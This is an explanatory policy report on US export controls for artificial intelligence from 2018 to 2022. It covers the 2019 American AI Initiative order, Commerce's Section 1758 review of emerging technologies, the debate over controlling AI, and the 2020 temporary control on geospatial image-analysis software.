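# Protecting the US Advantage in AI: Export Controls and China under the American AI Initiative

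## The 2019 order's aim of protecting American AI, and its view of China

President Donald Trump set up the American AI Initiative, the US government's strategy for artificial intelligence, by signing *Executive Order 13859* (2019) on 11 February 2019. The order, a written instruction to federal agencies, contains five principles and six objectives. Five of the objectives cover research investment, government data and computing, barriers to the use of AI, technical standards, and training. The sixth commits agencies to an action plan for protecting the US advantage in AI against "strategic competitors and foreign adversaries".

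Governments protect technology by means such as screening foreign investment, vetting visitors and prosecuting theft. For technology that companies sell or researchers share, the main US tool is export control. Congress rewrote the export control law in August 2018, six months before the order. Section 1758 of the new law, the Export Control Reform Act, requires the government to identify and control "emerging and foundational technologies". The order added nothing to these powers. Its closing provisions leave agencies' legal authority unchanged and make every task subject to available funds.

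### How US export controls work

Export controls require a government licence before listed goods, software or technical knowledge may go to a foreign country or person. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules for civilian goods with military uses. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, its recipient and its intended use.

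BIS lists the items it controls on the Commerce Control List and gives each entry a classification number. The first digit gives a broad category, such as electronics or computers, and the letter after it gives the kind of item. D stands for software and E for technology, meaning the know-how for developing, producing or using something. For example, 0D521 was the temporary number under which BIS controlled some geospatial AI software from January 2020. An item that is under BIS jurisdiction but not on the list is called EAR99, after the Export Administration Regulations. Exporters can send EAR99 items to most destinations without a licence, but not to embargoed countries, to barred recipients or for barred uses. In early 2019 the list had no general entry for AI software, so an AI product that matched no other entry was EAR99.

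US regulations treat the release of controlled source code to a foreign citizen as an export to that person's country, even if the code never leaves the United States. This is called a deemed export. If a company in California releases such code to an engineer who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, it needs whatever licence it would need to send the code to China. Releases to permanent US residents are not covered. The rule matters a good deal in AI because American laboratories and universities employ many researchers from abroad.

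The export regulations exclude two kinds of material. The first is published software and information, which anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction, though some encryption software is still covered. The second is the results of fundamental research, meaning work in science, engineering or mathematics that researchers intend to publish and on which they have accepted no secrecy restrictions. AI researchers release many of their methods as open papers and open code, which a licensing system cannot restrict.

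BIS can also control exports by recipient. Its Entity List names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, and this requirement can cover EAR99 goods, which usually don't need one.

Many entries on the Commerce Control List come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agree on which arms and dual-use goods to control. Its members decide by consensus, and each applies the lists through its own law. Russia is a member, but China is not. The United States can impose controls faster alone, but a foreign buyer may then get an equivalent product from another country, costing the American firm the sale without keeping the technology from the buyer.

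### The protection clauses

The order first mentions protection in its opening policy statement, where the Trump administration assigned the federal government four roles in AI. Three are supporting research, promoting public trust and training workers. The fourth is guarding American AI technology against "attempted acquisition" by the country's competitors and adversaries. "Acquisition" could cover theft, the purchase of a start-up, a lawful sale or the hiring of an engineer, which call for quite different responses from different agencies.

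Principle 1(e) turns this role into a two-part policy. The United States must promote an international environment that supports American AI research and "opens markets for American AI industries", while protecting its technological advantage and keeping "critical AI technologies" out of the hands of strategic competitors and adversarial nations. The White House fact sheet from the day of the launch, *President Donald J. Trump Is Accelerating America's Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, also joins the two aims with the word "while", in a single bullet point.

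The two aims conflict because a foreign country can acquire a technology by buying it. Suppose an American firm has a good image-recognition program. As long as the program is EAR99, the firm can sell it to most hospitals, factories and police forces in the world, and the revenue pays for the next version. If BIS then puts the program on the Commerce Control List with a licence requirement for China, the firm may lose a large market, its Chinese engineers in the United States may need deemed export licences to work on the source code, and its other foreign customers may worry that they will face restrictions too. If BIS doesn't control the program, a Chinese buyer can put it to military use or reverse-engineer it.

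The government can ease the conflict between the two aims by keeping allied markets open and restricting sales only to competitors, or by restricting only a short list of technologies. Both approaches are difficult with AI. China was a major market for American technology companies as well as the competitor that officials worried about most, and the same software often serves civilian and military users. A short list also requires someone to decide which AI technologies are "critical". The order does not specify how to decide that, or which aim takes priority when the two conflict.

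Section 9 of the 2019 order defines artificial intelligence as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI", and gives examples such as research, prototypes and data sets. This definition makes sense in a document about coordinating government programmes, but it would be useless for a control list, because an exporter must be able to tell whether a particular piece of software is covered, and most commercial AI does not come directly from federal investment. The order does not define "strategic competitor" or "adversarial nation".

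Objective 2(f) calls on the agencies carrying out the Initiative to develop and implement an action plan to protect the US advantage in AI "and technology critical to" the country's economic and national security interests. The plan therefore covers more than AI. It is to follow a separate National Security Presidential Memorandum of the same date (the protection memorandum).

Under Section 8, the National Security Adviser was to organise the drafting of the plan, together with the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the officials who had received the protection memorandum. The plan was due to reach the president within 120 days, by 11 June 2019, and could be "classified in full or in part". Once the president approved it, every agency that had received the memorandum was to apply the plan to all of its AI-related activities.

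The order does not contain the words "China" or "export", and "controls" occurs only once, in a passage about access to sensitive government data and models. The order gives the Secretary of Commerce two tasks, to prioritize AI in allocating supercomputing time and to produce a plan for technical standards through the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It gives the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) none. Describing the order as an export control measure against China therefore goes beyond its text, although official statements from the period make it reasonable to read the order as directed against China.

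### What is public about the memorandum and the plan

The protection memorandum is titled "Protecting the United States Advantage in Artificial Intelligence and Related Critical Technologies". Presidents use memoranda of this type to give instructions on security matters. According to *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity and AI* (2025), a guide from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the government need not print such directives in the Federal Register, its official journal, and may classify them highly. The Federation of American Scientists lists the memorandum in its index of Trump's first-term directives, with the title and date but "XX" in place of the number.

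According to the order, the memorandum directed the National Security Adviser to organise the action plan and went to agencies that the order does not name. The White House does not appear to have released the memorandum.

No known public document shows whether the National Security Adviser delivered the plan by 11 June 2019, whether Trump approved it, or what agencies did with it afterwards. The lack of documents is weak evidence either way, because Section 8 allowed for a plan that the public would never see. But there is no public basis for claiming that the plan recommended export controls on AI, or that a later Commerce rule put it into effect.

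The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *American Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), which reviews the Initiative's first year, does not mention the memorandum or the action plan. The report came out on 26 February 2020, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *White House Releases American AI Initiative* (2020), more than eight months after the plan was due. Its six headings differ from the order's six objectives. It places technical standards under the removal of barriers, omits the protection plan, and adds headings for international engagement and the government's own use of AI. The chapter on international engagement opens by quoting principle 1(e), but it ends the quotation after the words about opening markets, replacing the order's comma with a full stop and leaving out the clause on protection that follows. The executive summary does briefly mention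 protecting the country's technological advantage.

The report gives precise figures where there were results to show, such as $973.5 million of non-defence AI research in the 2020 budget year, but it has no comparable figure or milestone for protection. A public report for researchers and companies may have been the wrong place for a plan that security officials were handling in private, or protection may have mattered less to the science office than the order implied.

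The 2019 order remains in effect, according to a note in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of AI requirements across the government by the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of Congress. The 2019 order's unpublished plan is separate from the AI Action Plan of July 2025, a public document of 23 pages. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* explains that the 2025 plan came from a different order, which Trump signed in January 2025.

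### How officials spoke of China, 2017 to 2020

In July 2017 China's State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030. By 2030 China was to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation, with a core AI industry worth more than one trillion yuan. The plan also called for closer ties between civilian and military research. The best-known American reaction came from Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company and head of a Pentagon advisory board. At a Washington conference in November 2017, he accepted the Chinese timetable as realistic and predicted that China would catch up by 2020, be ahead by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030.

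The White House set out its general view in the National Security Strategy of December 2017, which described China and Russia as states that "challenge American power, influence, and interests" and accused China of stealing American intellectual property worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The strategy proposed to prioritise AI, among other technologies. It also gave the name National Security Innovation Base to the network of companies, universities and laboratories that officials wanted to protect. The White House used that name again in its fact sheet of February 2019, in a sentence about "those who illicitly acquire" American intellectual property. The order's other key phrase had also appeared earlier, in January 2018, when the Pentagon's public summary of its National Defense Strategy called China "a strategic competitor".

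The accusations became more specific in 2018. In March the US Trade Representative published findings on China's technology transfer practices, which covered pressure on foreign companies to hand over technology in exchange for market access, state-directed purchases of American firms, and intrusions into commercial computer networks. Vice President Mike Pence gave a speech at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, on 4 October, in which he said that the Communist Party aimed to control 90 percent of the world's most advanced industries, "including robotics, biotechnology, and artificial intelligence", and had told officials and businesses to obtain American intellectual property "by any means necessary".

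Readers in February 2019 could therefore easily tell that the order was referring to China, even though it didn't name the country. GovLoop, a news site for government employees, introduced the order as a response to China's race to take the lead in AI. It also repeated experts' complaint to the newspaper The Hill that the order set no tangible goals or timeline. The experts were right about the goals, since the order included no way to measure whether the United States was keeping its lead. But it did set many deadlines for paperwork, including the 120-day deadline in Section 8.

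Michael Kratsios, the White House official most closely associated with the Initiative, spoke about China more openly than the order's text. At the Web Summit in Lisbon in November 2019, Kratsios, by then US Chief Technology Officer, accused the Chinese government of using technology to censor and control its citizens, and urged European governments to stand with the United States against its influence. Three months later he co-signed the opening letter of the first annual report, which was again more guarded. In it, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy referred to "a time of global power competition" and to "authoritarian governments" that use AI against their own citizens, but named none. The Office proposed that America and its partners respond by remaining the "global hubs of innovation". Under this approach the country stays ahead by inventing faster, and export controls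 have no obvious place in it.

In October 2020, twenty months after the order, the White House publicly connected AI, China and export controls in its National Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technologies, a connection the order had left out. The strategy named China and listed AI among its priority technologies. It had one pillar for promoting innovation and another for protecting technological advantage, and the measures under the second included adequate export controls.

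### The dispute over the race

Critics of this language objected to the idea of a race, which implies a finishing line and a single winner, though they did not usually deny that China was a competitor. Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding made this objection in "Beyond the AI Arms Race", published in *Foreign Affairs* in November 2018. AI is a broad set of techniques with uses throughout the economy, and the American and Chinese AI sectors shared research, staff and investment. An advance in medical imaging in Shanghai does not make patients in Boston worse off. If officials see every Chinese gain as an American loss, they will tend to cut ties that benefit the United States, starting with the foreign students and researchers its laboratories depend on.

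Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh had also warned earlier that year, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, that a developer who believes the winner will take everything has a reason to cut corners on safety. Rivals who see this have the same reason, so talk of a race can help start one, even if the original fear was exaggerated.

Defenders of protection replied that their case rested on evidence about China, not on a metaphor. China had published a state plan with dates and targets, and its policy was to move civilian technology into the armed forces. Its 2017 intelligence law obliges organisations and citizens to help the security services, so a sale to a private Chinese company carries a risk that a sale to a Canadian one does not. Michael Brown and Pavneet Singh, writing for the Pentagon's technology investment office in January 2018, estimated that Chinese investors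 had taken part in 10 to 16 percent of all US venture capital deals from 2015 to 2017, and warned that the government had no overall picture of the technology leaving the country. On this view, openness was already one-sided, and delay was harmful because the United States could not take back know-how once it had left.

The reply is convincing on theft, coerced transfer and sales to military users, which a government would want to act against whether or not it believed in a race. It is much less convincing as a case for restricting AI research or ordinary commercial software. Most of the evidence concerned high technology in general, and much of what Chinese developers could learn from American AI was already published. Protection makes most sense for things that are scarce, hard to copy and not yet published, which is one reason later policy moved towards chips.

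The AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens with a "race to achieve global dominance". A commentator at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) agreed that the United States should extend its lead but saw a tension in publicly calling for "dominance". The 2019 order used neither "race" nor "dominance". It asked agencies to protect "critical" AI without saying which AI was critical, a question the Commerce Department was already trying to answer under Section 1758.

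## Commerce's attempt to decide which AI to control, 2018 to 2022

The Commerce Department began looking for AI technologies to control before the 2019 order that launched the American AI Initiative, and it did so under separate legal authority. Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act, which became law on 13 August 2018, required the search. By that November, BIS had published a list of AI technologies it might control.

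Congress passed the Act together with a law strengthening the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the group of agencies that screens foreign purchases of American companies. The law firm Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) describes Section 1758 as part of that larger reform. Section 1758 addresses the problem that a foreign investor or partner can learn how a young company's technology works long before any government puts it on a control list.

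### What Section 1758 requires

Section 1758, in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, first requires the president to set up a "regular, ongoing interagency process" with the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State to identify emerging and foundational technologies. A technology qualifies only if it is essential to national security and falls outside the existing legal categories of critical technology. Officials must draw on public and classified information, CFIUS's reviews and a committee of outside advisers, and must give the public a chance to comment.

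The agencies must weigh three matters:

- how far foreign countries have developed the technology
- how export controls might affect its development in the United States
- how well controls would limit its spread abroad

The statute does not specify how much weight to give each factor, or whether an unfavorable finding on one rules out a control.

Commerce then decides how strict the control should be, taking into account who might use the technology and for what. At a minimum, it must require a licence for exports to any country under a US embargo, including an arms embargo. This covers China, to which Congress has barred military sales since the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. So once the agencies had identified an AI technology under Section 1758, Commerce would normally have had to require a licence to export it to China. But it need not require one when an American company sells a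 finished product that it generally offers to its customers, or when a company contributes to work on technical standards. Commerce could therefore have controlled the know-how behind an AI product without restricting ordinary sales of the product.

The State Department must also propose that the relevant international group, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, control each identified technology. If the group has not adopted the control after three years, the responsible agency may decide whether security concerns justify keeping it as a unilateral US control.

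Identifying a technology under Section 1758 also affects foreign investment, because the technology automatically counts as a "critical technology" in CFIUS reviews. Certain foreign investors in companies that have it must notify the committee. If Commerce has not identified the technology, CFIUS can still examine a deal, but it may have to find the deal on its own.

### The notice of November 2018

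The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened the process on 19 November 2018 with *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*. This was an advance notice of proposed rulemaking (ANPRM), a request for information that an agency issues before drafting a rule. The notice imposed no restrictions but listed 14 broad categories of technology, including biotechnology, quantum computing, robotics and hypersonics. BIS called the categories representative and said it would look within them for specific technologies to control.

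The category for AI and machine learning has 11 entries. Five are general techniques: neural networks (including deep learning), reinforcement learning, evolutionary computation, expert systems and planning. Four are for working with images, sound or text: computer vision, speech and audio processing, natural language processing, and the manipulation of recordings, such as voice cloning. The other two are AI cloud technologies and AI chipsets. Some other categories also involve AI, such as advanced surveillance, which lists faceprints and voiceprints, and robotics, which lists swarms.

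The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked the public seven questions. It wanted to know how to define an emerging technology, what criteria to use to judge its importance to national security, where to find information, and whether it had missed any categories. It also asked how developed the technologies were in the United States and abroad, how controls would affect American leadership, and whether there were other approaches, including how mature a technology should be before BIS considers controlling it. The notice excluded fundamental research. Comments were originally due on 19 December, but BIS extended the deadline to 10 January 2019 after requests for more time.

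The entries name fields of computer science, which are much too broad for a control list. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2019), a digital rights group, noted in its comment that companies had used expert systems for almost 40 years and that natural language processing went back to the 1950s. The notice gives machine translation as an example of natural language processing, and scheduling and game playing as examples of planning. These entries would cover a free translation website, an airline's timetable software and a chess program if they were used as control text.

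The hardware entries had a similar problem. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2019), the trade body for American chipmakers, explained in its comment that existing controls on microprocessors specify measurable properties such as processing speed. The notice instead listed "systems-on-chip", which could cover any chip with a processor, memory and input and output connections. Companies around the world had sold such chips for decades, and an exporter would not be able to tell which ones needed a licence.

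### The case against broad controls

BIS received 246 responses, according to *Unfinished Business*, a staff report for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress (Rafaelof 2021). Technology companies and researchers mostly urged BIS to impose only light controls on AI. They doubted that controls would work and feared major damage at home.

They doubted that controls would work, first because the technology was also available abroad. R. David Edelman, a technology policy researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had advised President Obama, said in the New York Times article *Curbs on A.I. Exports?* that the core of these technologies was "international and freely available". The regulations already excluded published software, so BIS could not have stopped a Chinese laboratory from downloading it. The Semiconductor Industry Association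 wanted BIS to control only technologies exclusive to the United States, and proposed identifying them by asking companies whether a foreign competitor could readily take their place. Companies probably know their rivals best, but they also have a commercial reason to say that one could, since their technology would then not be controlled.

Even unpublished software is hard to contain. Jason Matheny, director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), wrote in the centre's comment, *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (Matheny, 2019), that software is easy to copy or steal, and that the mix of algorithms, model parameters and data in an AI system is hard to define legally. He expected a vague rule to lead careful researchers to share less than the law allowed and unscrupulous ones to exploit the ambiguity. Jack Clark, then head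 of policy at OpenAI, also saw little room for effective controls, and in the New York Times article he called the number of cases in which the government could control exports well enough "very, very, very small" and the chance of error quite large.

Commenters also expected controls to weaken the American industry they were supposed to protect. *Comments to U.S. Department of Commerce*, from the free-market R Street Institute, stressed that developers worldwide built AI applications with American tools such as Google's TensorFlow software library and Amazon's cloud service. R Street regarded this as a form of soft power, because American companies' views on privacy and surveillance would shape what people built on their platforms. The commercial argument is stronger than the one about soft power, because anyone can use an open software library for surveillance as easily as for medicine,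 and R Street gave no evidence that American tools had restrained their users.

The argument about hiring was better supported. According to Matheny, more than half of Silicon Valley's technology workers were immigrants, and deemed export rules would have required some of them to hold licences for work they were already doing. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned that such employees would usually leave for foreign competitors, and asked BIS to exempt regular full-time staff. It also reported that some multinational customers were removing American chips from their product designs because they no longer trusted American companies to be reliable suppliers. It acknowledged that some of this distrust was unrelated to export controls.

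Military and civilian uses of AI were also difficult to separate, and Edelman thought it might be impossible. The same object-recognition software can help a car avoid a pedestrian or a drone find a target, depending on who uses it and why. The Semiconductor Industry Association therefore suggested that BIS should often restrict particular users and uses instead of whole technologies, as it already did through the Entity List. This would spare most customers, but BIS would need to know who the final user is, which is difficult in China because state policy encourages civilian companies to share technology with the armed forces.

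### What narrow controls might have covered

Few of the commenters opposed every control, but they disagreed about which technologies to control. The Semiconductor Industry Association proposed a definition under which BIS would have to show that a technology was essential to national security, was still in development, and was not available or under development abroad. BIS would also have to show that a control would not harm American research. These conditions go further than Section 1758, which requires agencies to consider such factors but does not make each one a condition for imposing a control. Very little AI could have met the association's definition, since almost every branch of AI was under development in several countries.

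Matheny's proposals, in CSET's comment, were more specific. He supported narrow controls on AI products designed for police and intelligence agencies, on components for automated censorship when the buyer was a concern, and on biometric tools for mass surveillance. He opposed controls on AI chips, arguing that China would replace US chips with its own. As an example, he cited US controls that had stopped Intel from supplying processors for a Chinese supercomputer. China used locally designed processors instead and soon had the world's fastest computer. Intel lost hundreds of millions of dollars in sales, and Chinese chip designers gained money and experience.

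Matheny did recommend controls on the equipment that makes chips. Companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands produced more than 90 percent of it, a single advanced lithography machine cost about $120 million, and no one could smuggle such a machine out unnoticed. CSET developed this case further in 2020. The objections to software controls don't apply to this equipment, because it has few suppliers and officials can define and trace it.

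After the comment period had closed, three researchers linked to Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI turned several of these arguments into a general test. In August 2019, Jade Leung, Sophie-Charlotte Fischer and Allan Dafoe argued in *Export Controls in the Age of AI* that a control works best when the countries imposing it dominate the market and the item is physically easy to track. Most AI failed on both counts, since American companies had few clear monopolies in it and anyone with an internet connection could send an algorithm abroad. They too made an exception for the equipment and expertise behind AI chips.

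They supported their warning about costs with two historical cases. In the 1990s, controls on encryption failed to stop its spread and cost American companies hundreds of millions of dollars in lost sales. The second case was commercial satellites, which a 1999 law placed under arms export rules. The American share of the world market for satellite components fell from 90 percent in 1995 to 56 percent in 1999. These figures are weak evidence, since nearly all of that fall must have come before the law could have had much effect. The encryption case is much closer to AI, because it also involved software that foreign programmers could write for themselves.

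Leung and colleagues wanted the United States to improve science education, speed up visas for foreign researchers, and work with allies and sometimes with China on AI safety and standards, rather than rely on export controls. They considered the 2019 order a step in this direction. These measures would help the United States invent faster, but they would not by themselves stop a foreign army from buying a particular American product, which was the problem Section 1758 addressed.

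### The security case for acting

On 18 July 2019 the Senate Banking Committee held a hearing on how Commerce was carrying out the new law. The transcript, *Export Control Reform Implementation* (2020), presents controls more favourably than most of the comments from industry. Mike Crapo, the Republican chairman, argued that well-guarded rules on exports and investment would make a productive relationship with China possible. Sherrod Brown, the committee's senior Democrat, pointed to China's heavy investment in AI and its history of using commercial technology to modernise its armed forces. He wanted a forceful response, preferably with allies.

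Nova Daly, a former Treasury official who had run CFIUS's reviews, described seeing Chinese state-controlled entities in California trying to invest in companies with critical technology. Daly believed they were acting for state purposes rather than for profit. If so, the usual commercial safeguards offer less protection, because a state-backed buyer may pay for know-how that would never earn the money back. Daly thought the United States should seek agreement with its allies but be ready to act alone.

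Eric Hirschhorn, who had led BIS under President Obama, told the senators that export controls were meant to keep the best equipment from the country's adversaries on the battlefield. He supported the new law but explained why emerging technologies are so hard to regulate. Until people apply a technology in fairly specific ways, officials can't write a rule precise enough for exporters to follow. Foundational technologies have the opposite problem, because by the time they are in wide use, foreign companies usually sell them too. Hirschhorn advised waiting until military applications begin to take shape and then controlling those applications. But the underlying know-how may have left the country by then, and that risk was much of the reason for Section 1758.

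Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown researcher who also worked at CSET, compared the case for controlling the data, algorithms and computing power that machine learning systems need. Companies already guard their data, and researchers publish their algorithms, so export controls on either would add little. Computing power comes from physical machines, which governments can control more easily. It was also becoming more important, as OpenAI estimated that the amount used in leading systems had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Buchanan concluded that any useful controls would target hardware, probably the machines that make specialised AI chips, and would need the help of allies.

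The security case was persuasive about China's intentions and the need for some controls, but it gave BIS little help with the 11 AI entries, most of which concerned algorithms. No witness proposed wording for a control on computer vision or reinforcement learning.

### No general AI rule

Daly told the committee that BIS would "very soon" propose a rule on a first group of emerging technologies. The process produced no general control on AI software, in 2019 or later. According to Rafaelof, the first items BIS formally controlled as emerging technologies, in June 2020, were 24 items related to chemical and biological weapons, pathogens and associated equipment. They came out of talks with other countries and had no apparent connection to the categories in the 2018 notice. BIS had put a temporary control on some software for analysing geospatial images in January 2020, but never said it was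 acting on its emerging technologies list.

On 27 August 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began the other half of its task, identifying foundational technologies, with *Identification and Review of Controls for Certain Foundational Technologies* (2020). This was again an advance notice, and it did not list any AI fields. BIS asked for a definition of "foundational" and for criteria, and proposed to re-examine items that it controlled lightly or classed as EAR99. Its examples were chipmaking equipment and associated software, lasers, sensors and underwater systems. The notice linked these to military innovation in China, Russia or Venezuela, whereas the 2018 notice had not named China.

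BIS described essential foundational technologies as those that may warrant stricter controls if one of their applications threatens national security. This is close to circular, since BIS was asking the public which technologies warranted stricter controls. But the notice did clarify what counted as "technology". The Semiconductor Industry Association had argued that the 2018 exercise could cover only know-how, the narrow legal meaning of the term. BIS stated that, for foundational technologies, the term also included software and physical goods. It received 54 comments and had published nothing further on the subject by June 2021.

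Rafaelof's report that month concluded that Commerce had "failed to carry out its responsibilities". Rafaelof argued that the delay had let companies keep exporting technologies that might later need a licence, and had left CFIUS without a clear guide to which investments investors must report. Foreign investors had put just over $17 billion into American AI start-ups in 2019 and 2020, and an earlier list would probably have made some of those deals reportable. But the figure covers all foreign investment, so it does not measure how much technology China obtained. CFIUS could act without a list, as it did in May 2020 when it stopped Ekso Bionics, a Californian maker of robotic exoskeletons, from forming a joint venture with Chinese investors.

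The criticism is only partly fair. Section 1758 sets no deadline for identifying technologies, defines neither of its key terms, and calls for controls rather than one complete list. BIS was also short of staff. Hirschhorn had told the Senate that it often had a single specialist for a whole field and that its budget of about $114 million should be at least $130 million. But BIS made little use of the help it had. Congress had recommended that the expert advisory committee meet at least every 120 days, yet it did not meet under its new mandate until May 2020, 21 months after the Act became law.

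Commission staff wrote the June report, which did not necessarily reflect the commissioners' views. Later that year, the commission itself made a recommendation that would have reduced Commerce's role. It asked Congress to create a review group, chaired by the Secretary of Defense, that would identify critical technologies and direct Commerce to control them (The Wall Street Journal, 2021).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its approach on 23 May 2022, in a proposed rule on four marine toxins. BIS acknowledged in *Commerce Control List* (2022) that sorting technologies into "emerging" and "foundational" had sometimes delayed controls, and announced that it would call all of them "Section 1758 technologies". The toxins were hard to classify because they occur in nature and so are not new, but new methods had made them easier to produce and purify. A technology could also be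 established at one company and still under development at another. In a statement on the rule, BIS added that there was no legal difference between the two terms, so officials had spent time on a distinction that the law did not require them to make.

From then on, BIS could consider one item at a time without first deciding how to label it. In September 2022, for example, it asked for comments on one laboratory instrument, the automated peptide synthesizer, which can make toxins easier to produce (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). This method suits toxins and instruments because a regulation can name them and state their properties. It helped less with AI, where the main obstacle had been describing the software precisely enough to control it. BIS had attempted such a description in January 2020, in its control on software for analysing geospatial images.

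## The 2020 control on software for analysing geospatial images, and its expiry

BIS controlled one kind of AI software for three years from 6 January 2020, under a rule titled *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020). The rule covered programs for training a neural network to find objects in geospatial images, which are pictures tied to places on the earth's surface, such as satellite photographs. Armies use these images to find vehicles and bases, and companies use them to monitor crops and trade. The law firm Akin Gump, in *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control* (2020), called the rule the first explicit control on AI software with both civilian and military uses.

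### What the rule covered

The control covered only software "specially designed" for training a deep convolutional neural network to analyse geospatial images and point clouds automatically. A convolutional network passes an image through layers of small filters, which detect simple patterns such as edges and combine them into shapes. A deep one has a few to several dozen such layers. A point cloud is a set of points with coordinates, like those a laser scanner records when it measures a building.

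The software also had to have all four of these features:

1. It has a graphical interface in which the user marks objects, such as vehicles or houses. This produces positive samples, which show the object of interest, and negative samples, which do not.
2. It normalises the positive samples, adjusting their scale, colour and rotation. A truck then looks much the same whether the camera was high or low, the light was strong or weak, and the truck faced north or east.
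3. It trains the network to detect the object from the positive and negative samples.
4. It uses the trained network to find the object in geospatial images, by matching the "rotational pattern" of the samples with that of objects in the images.

Exporters needed a licence for every destination except Canada, so the control covered Britain as well as China. Under the *Regional stability* section of the export regulations, BIS reviewed applications case by case to determine whether the export could add to any country's military capabilities in a way that would upset a region's military balance. The only exception to the licence requirement was for official use by US government agencies and their staff.

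The rule applied only to software. As Akin Gump pointed out, it did not cover services, equipment or the know-how needed to develop the software. Open-source tools for the same purpose could still be downloaded freely, like other published software.

### The temporary procedure

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used a procedure it had created in April 2012 for items that seem to need a control but have no entry on the Commerce Control List. BIS called the new group of entries the 0Y521 series (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2012). The Y stands for the letter that shows the kind of item, so software becomes 0D521. The Commerce Department can add an item if the Defense and State Departments agree that it gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy reasons justify a control. Companies can't appeal the decision.

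Some commenters on the proposed version in 2011 warned BIS not to overuse the procedure. BIS said in the final rule that it intended a "fairly high threshold", and it has rarely used the series. Earlier entries covered biosensor systems and an epoxy that hides the workings of components from X-ray microscopes.

An entry lasts one year. BIS can extend it twice, by one year each time, if the government has proposed the control to the relevant international group. For any longer extension, the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who heads BIS, must find that it serves national security or foreign policy and publish that finding. If BIS does nothing, the item becomes EAR99.

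The procedure is attractive because it is fast. BIS put the geospatial rule into effect on the day it was published, saying that immediate control was in the interests of national security, and asked for comments afterwards. It did not explain what threat made the control urgent. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *U.S. Department of Commerce Imposes Immediate Export Controls on Artificial Intelligence Software* (2020), thought the likely reason was the military value of detecting and identifying threats quickly from a distance.

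### How it applied to products and people

Suppose an American company sells three programs for satellite images. A customer using the first, TrainView, marks fuel trucks on the screen. TrainView then normalises the samples, trains a network on them and finds fuel trucks in new images. It has all four features, so the company needs a licence to sell it abroad, except in Canada.

The second program, TrainScript, does the same work without a graphical interface. The customer's programmer supplies a folder of labelled images and starts the training with a script. TrainScript lacks the first feature, so it probably falls outside 0D521. But the company could not safely avoid the rule by selling a separate marking tool alongside it. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advised that the control would probably reach separate programs that have all four features when they work together.

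The third program, TruckFinder, contains a network the company has already trained. The customer loads an image and gets back the positions of the fuel trucks. TruckFinder doesn't train anything, so it is outside 0D521 too. BIS did not control the weights of trained AI models, the numbers a network learns in training, until 2025. Both TrainScript and TruckFinder would be EAR99 unless they matched another entry on the list.

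Exempting TrainScript is hard to justify on security grounds, since any army with a few programmers could use it to do everything TrainView does. The case for exempting TruckFinder is stronger, because it finds only fuel trucks, while a TrainView customer can train the program to find a new type of missile launcher. But a foreign army could use TruckFinder without training it first.

The four features make more sense if officials were describing one particular product. According to Akin Gump, officials usually find candidates for the temporary series when a company asks the government how to classify its product. The rule does not mention such a request, so the idea that officials had one product in mind remains a guess.

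The rule also affected people working inside the United States. Suppose an Indian citizen on a work visa had written much of TrainView's source code in California. On Friday 3 January 2020 the engineer could open and edit that code freely. From Monday 6 January the company needed a deemed export licence to show the engineer the code again. Akin Gump warned that this applied even to the person who had created the software. The company needed no such licence for a Canadian colleague, or for an Indian one with permanent US residence.

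The engineer could still run the compiled program in the office, because the deemed export rule covers only source code. The engineer could also discuss the program's methods with colleagues, since BIS had not controlled the know-how. But Wilson Sonsini expected a licence to take three months or more, a long time for a small company to keep a main developer away from the code. Sending a bug fix to a foreign customer who had bought the program in 2019 might also require a licence. The maximum civil penalty was about $305,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and a company could be liable even for an accidental violation.

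### Unclear terms

BIS's description of the controlled software was much narrower than the AI entries in its 2018 notice, but it left some terms undefined, most importantly "geospatial". Akin Gump noted that some readers might limit the word to images and laser scans from satellites or surveillance aircraft, while others might include any data tied to a location. The broader reading could cover scans from a car's sensors, footage from a rooftop security camera, or even a panoramic phone video with GPS data.

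This is why several commentators thought the rule might apply to self-driving cars, which use laser scans and images to build maps and recognise objects. *U.S. Adopts Strict Controls for Export of Certain Geo-Spatial Imagery Software Technology* (Braverman and Wong, 2020) treated some software for autonomous vehicles as covered. Another law firm, Procopio, described the rule as "banning" exports, but exporters could apply for licences.

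The optics society SPIE objected to the rule's wording in a public comment, summarised in *Export Control on Artificial Intelligence Software May Have Unintended Consequences*. SPIE thought BIS had probably meant to restrict only the analysis of aerial images, but worried that officials might later interpret the rule more broadly. The second feature, correcting for rotation, supports the narrow reading because it is very useful in pictures taken from above, where a truck can point in any direction, and much less useful in pictures taken from the road, where trucks are almost always upright. But a car company that relied on this inference would have risked a $305,000 penalty.

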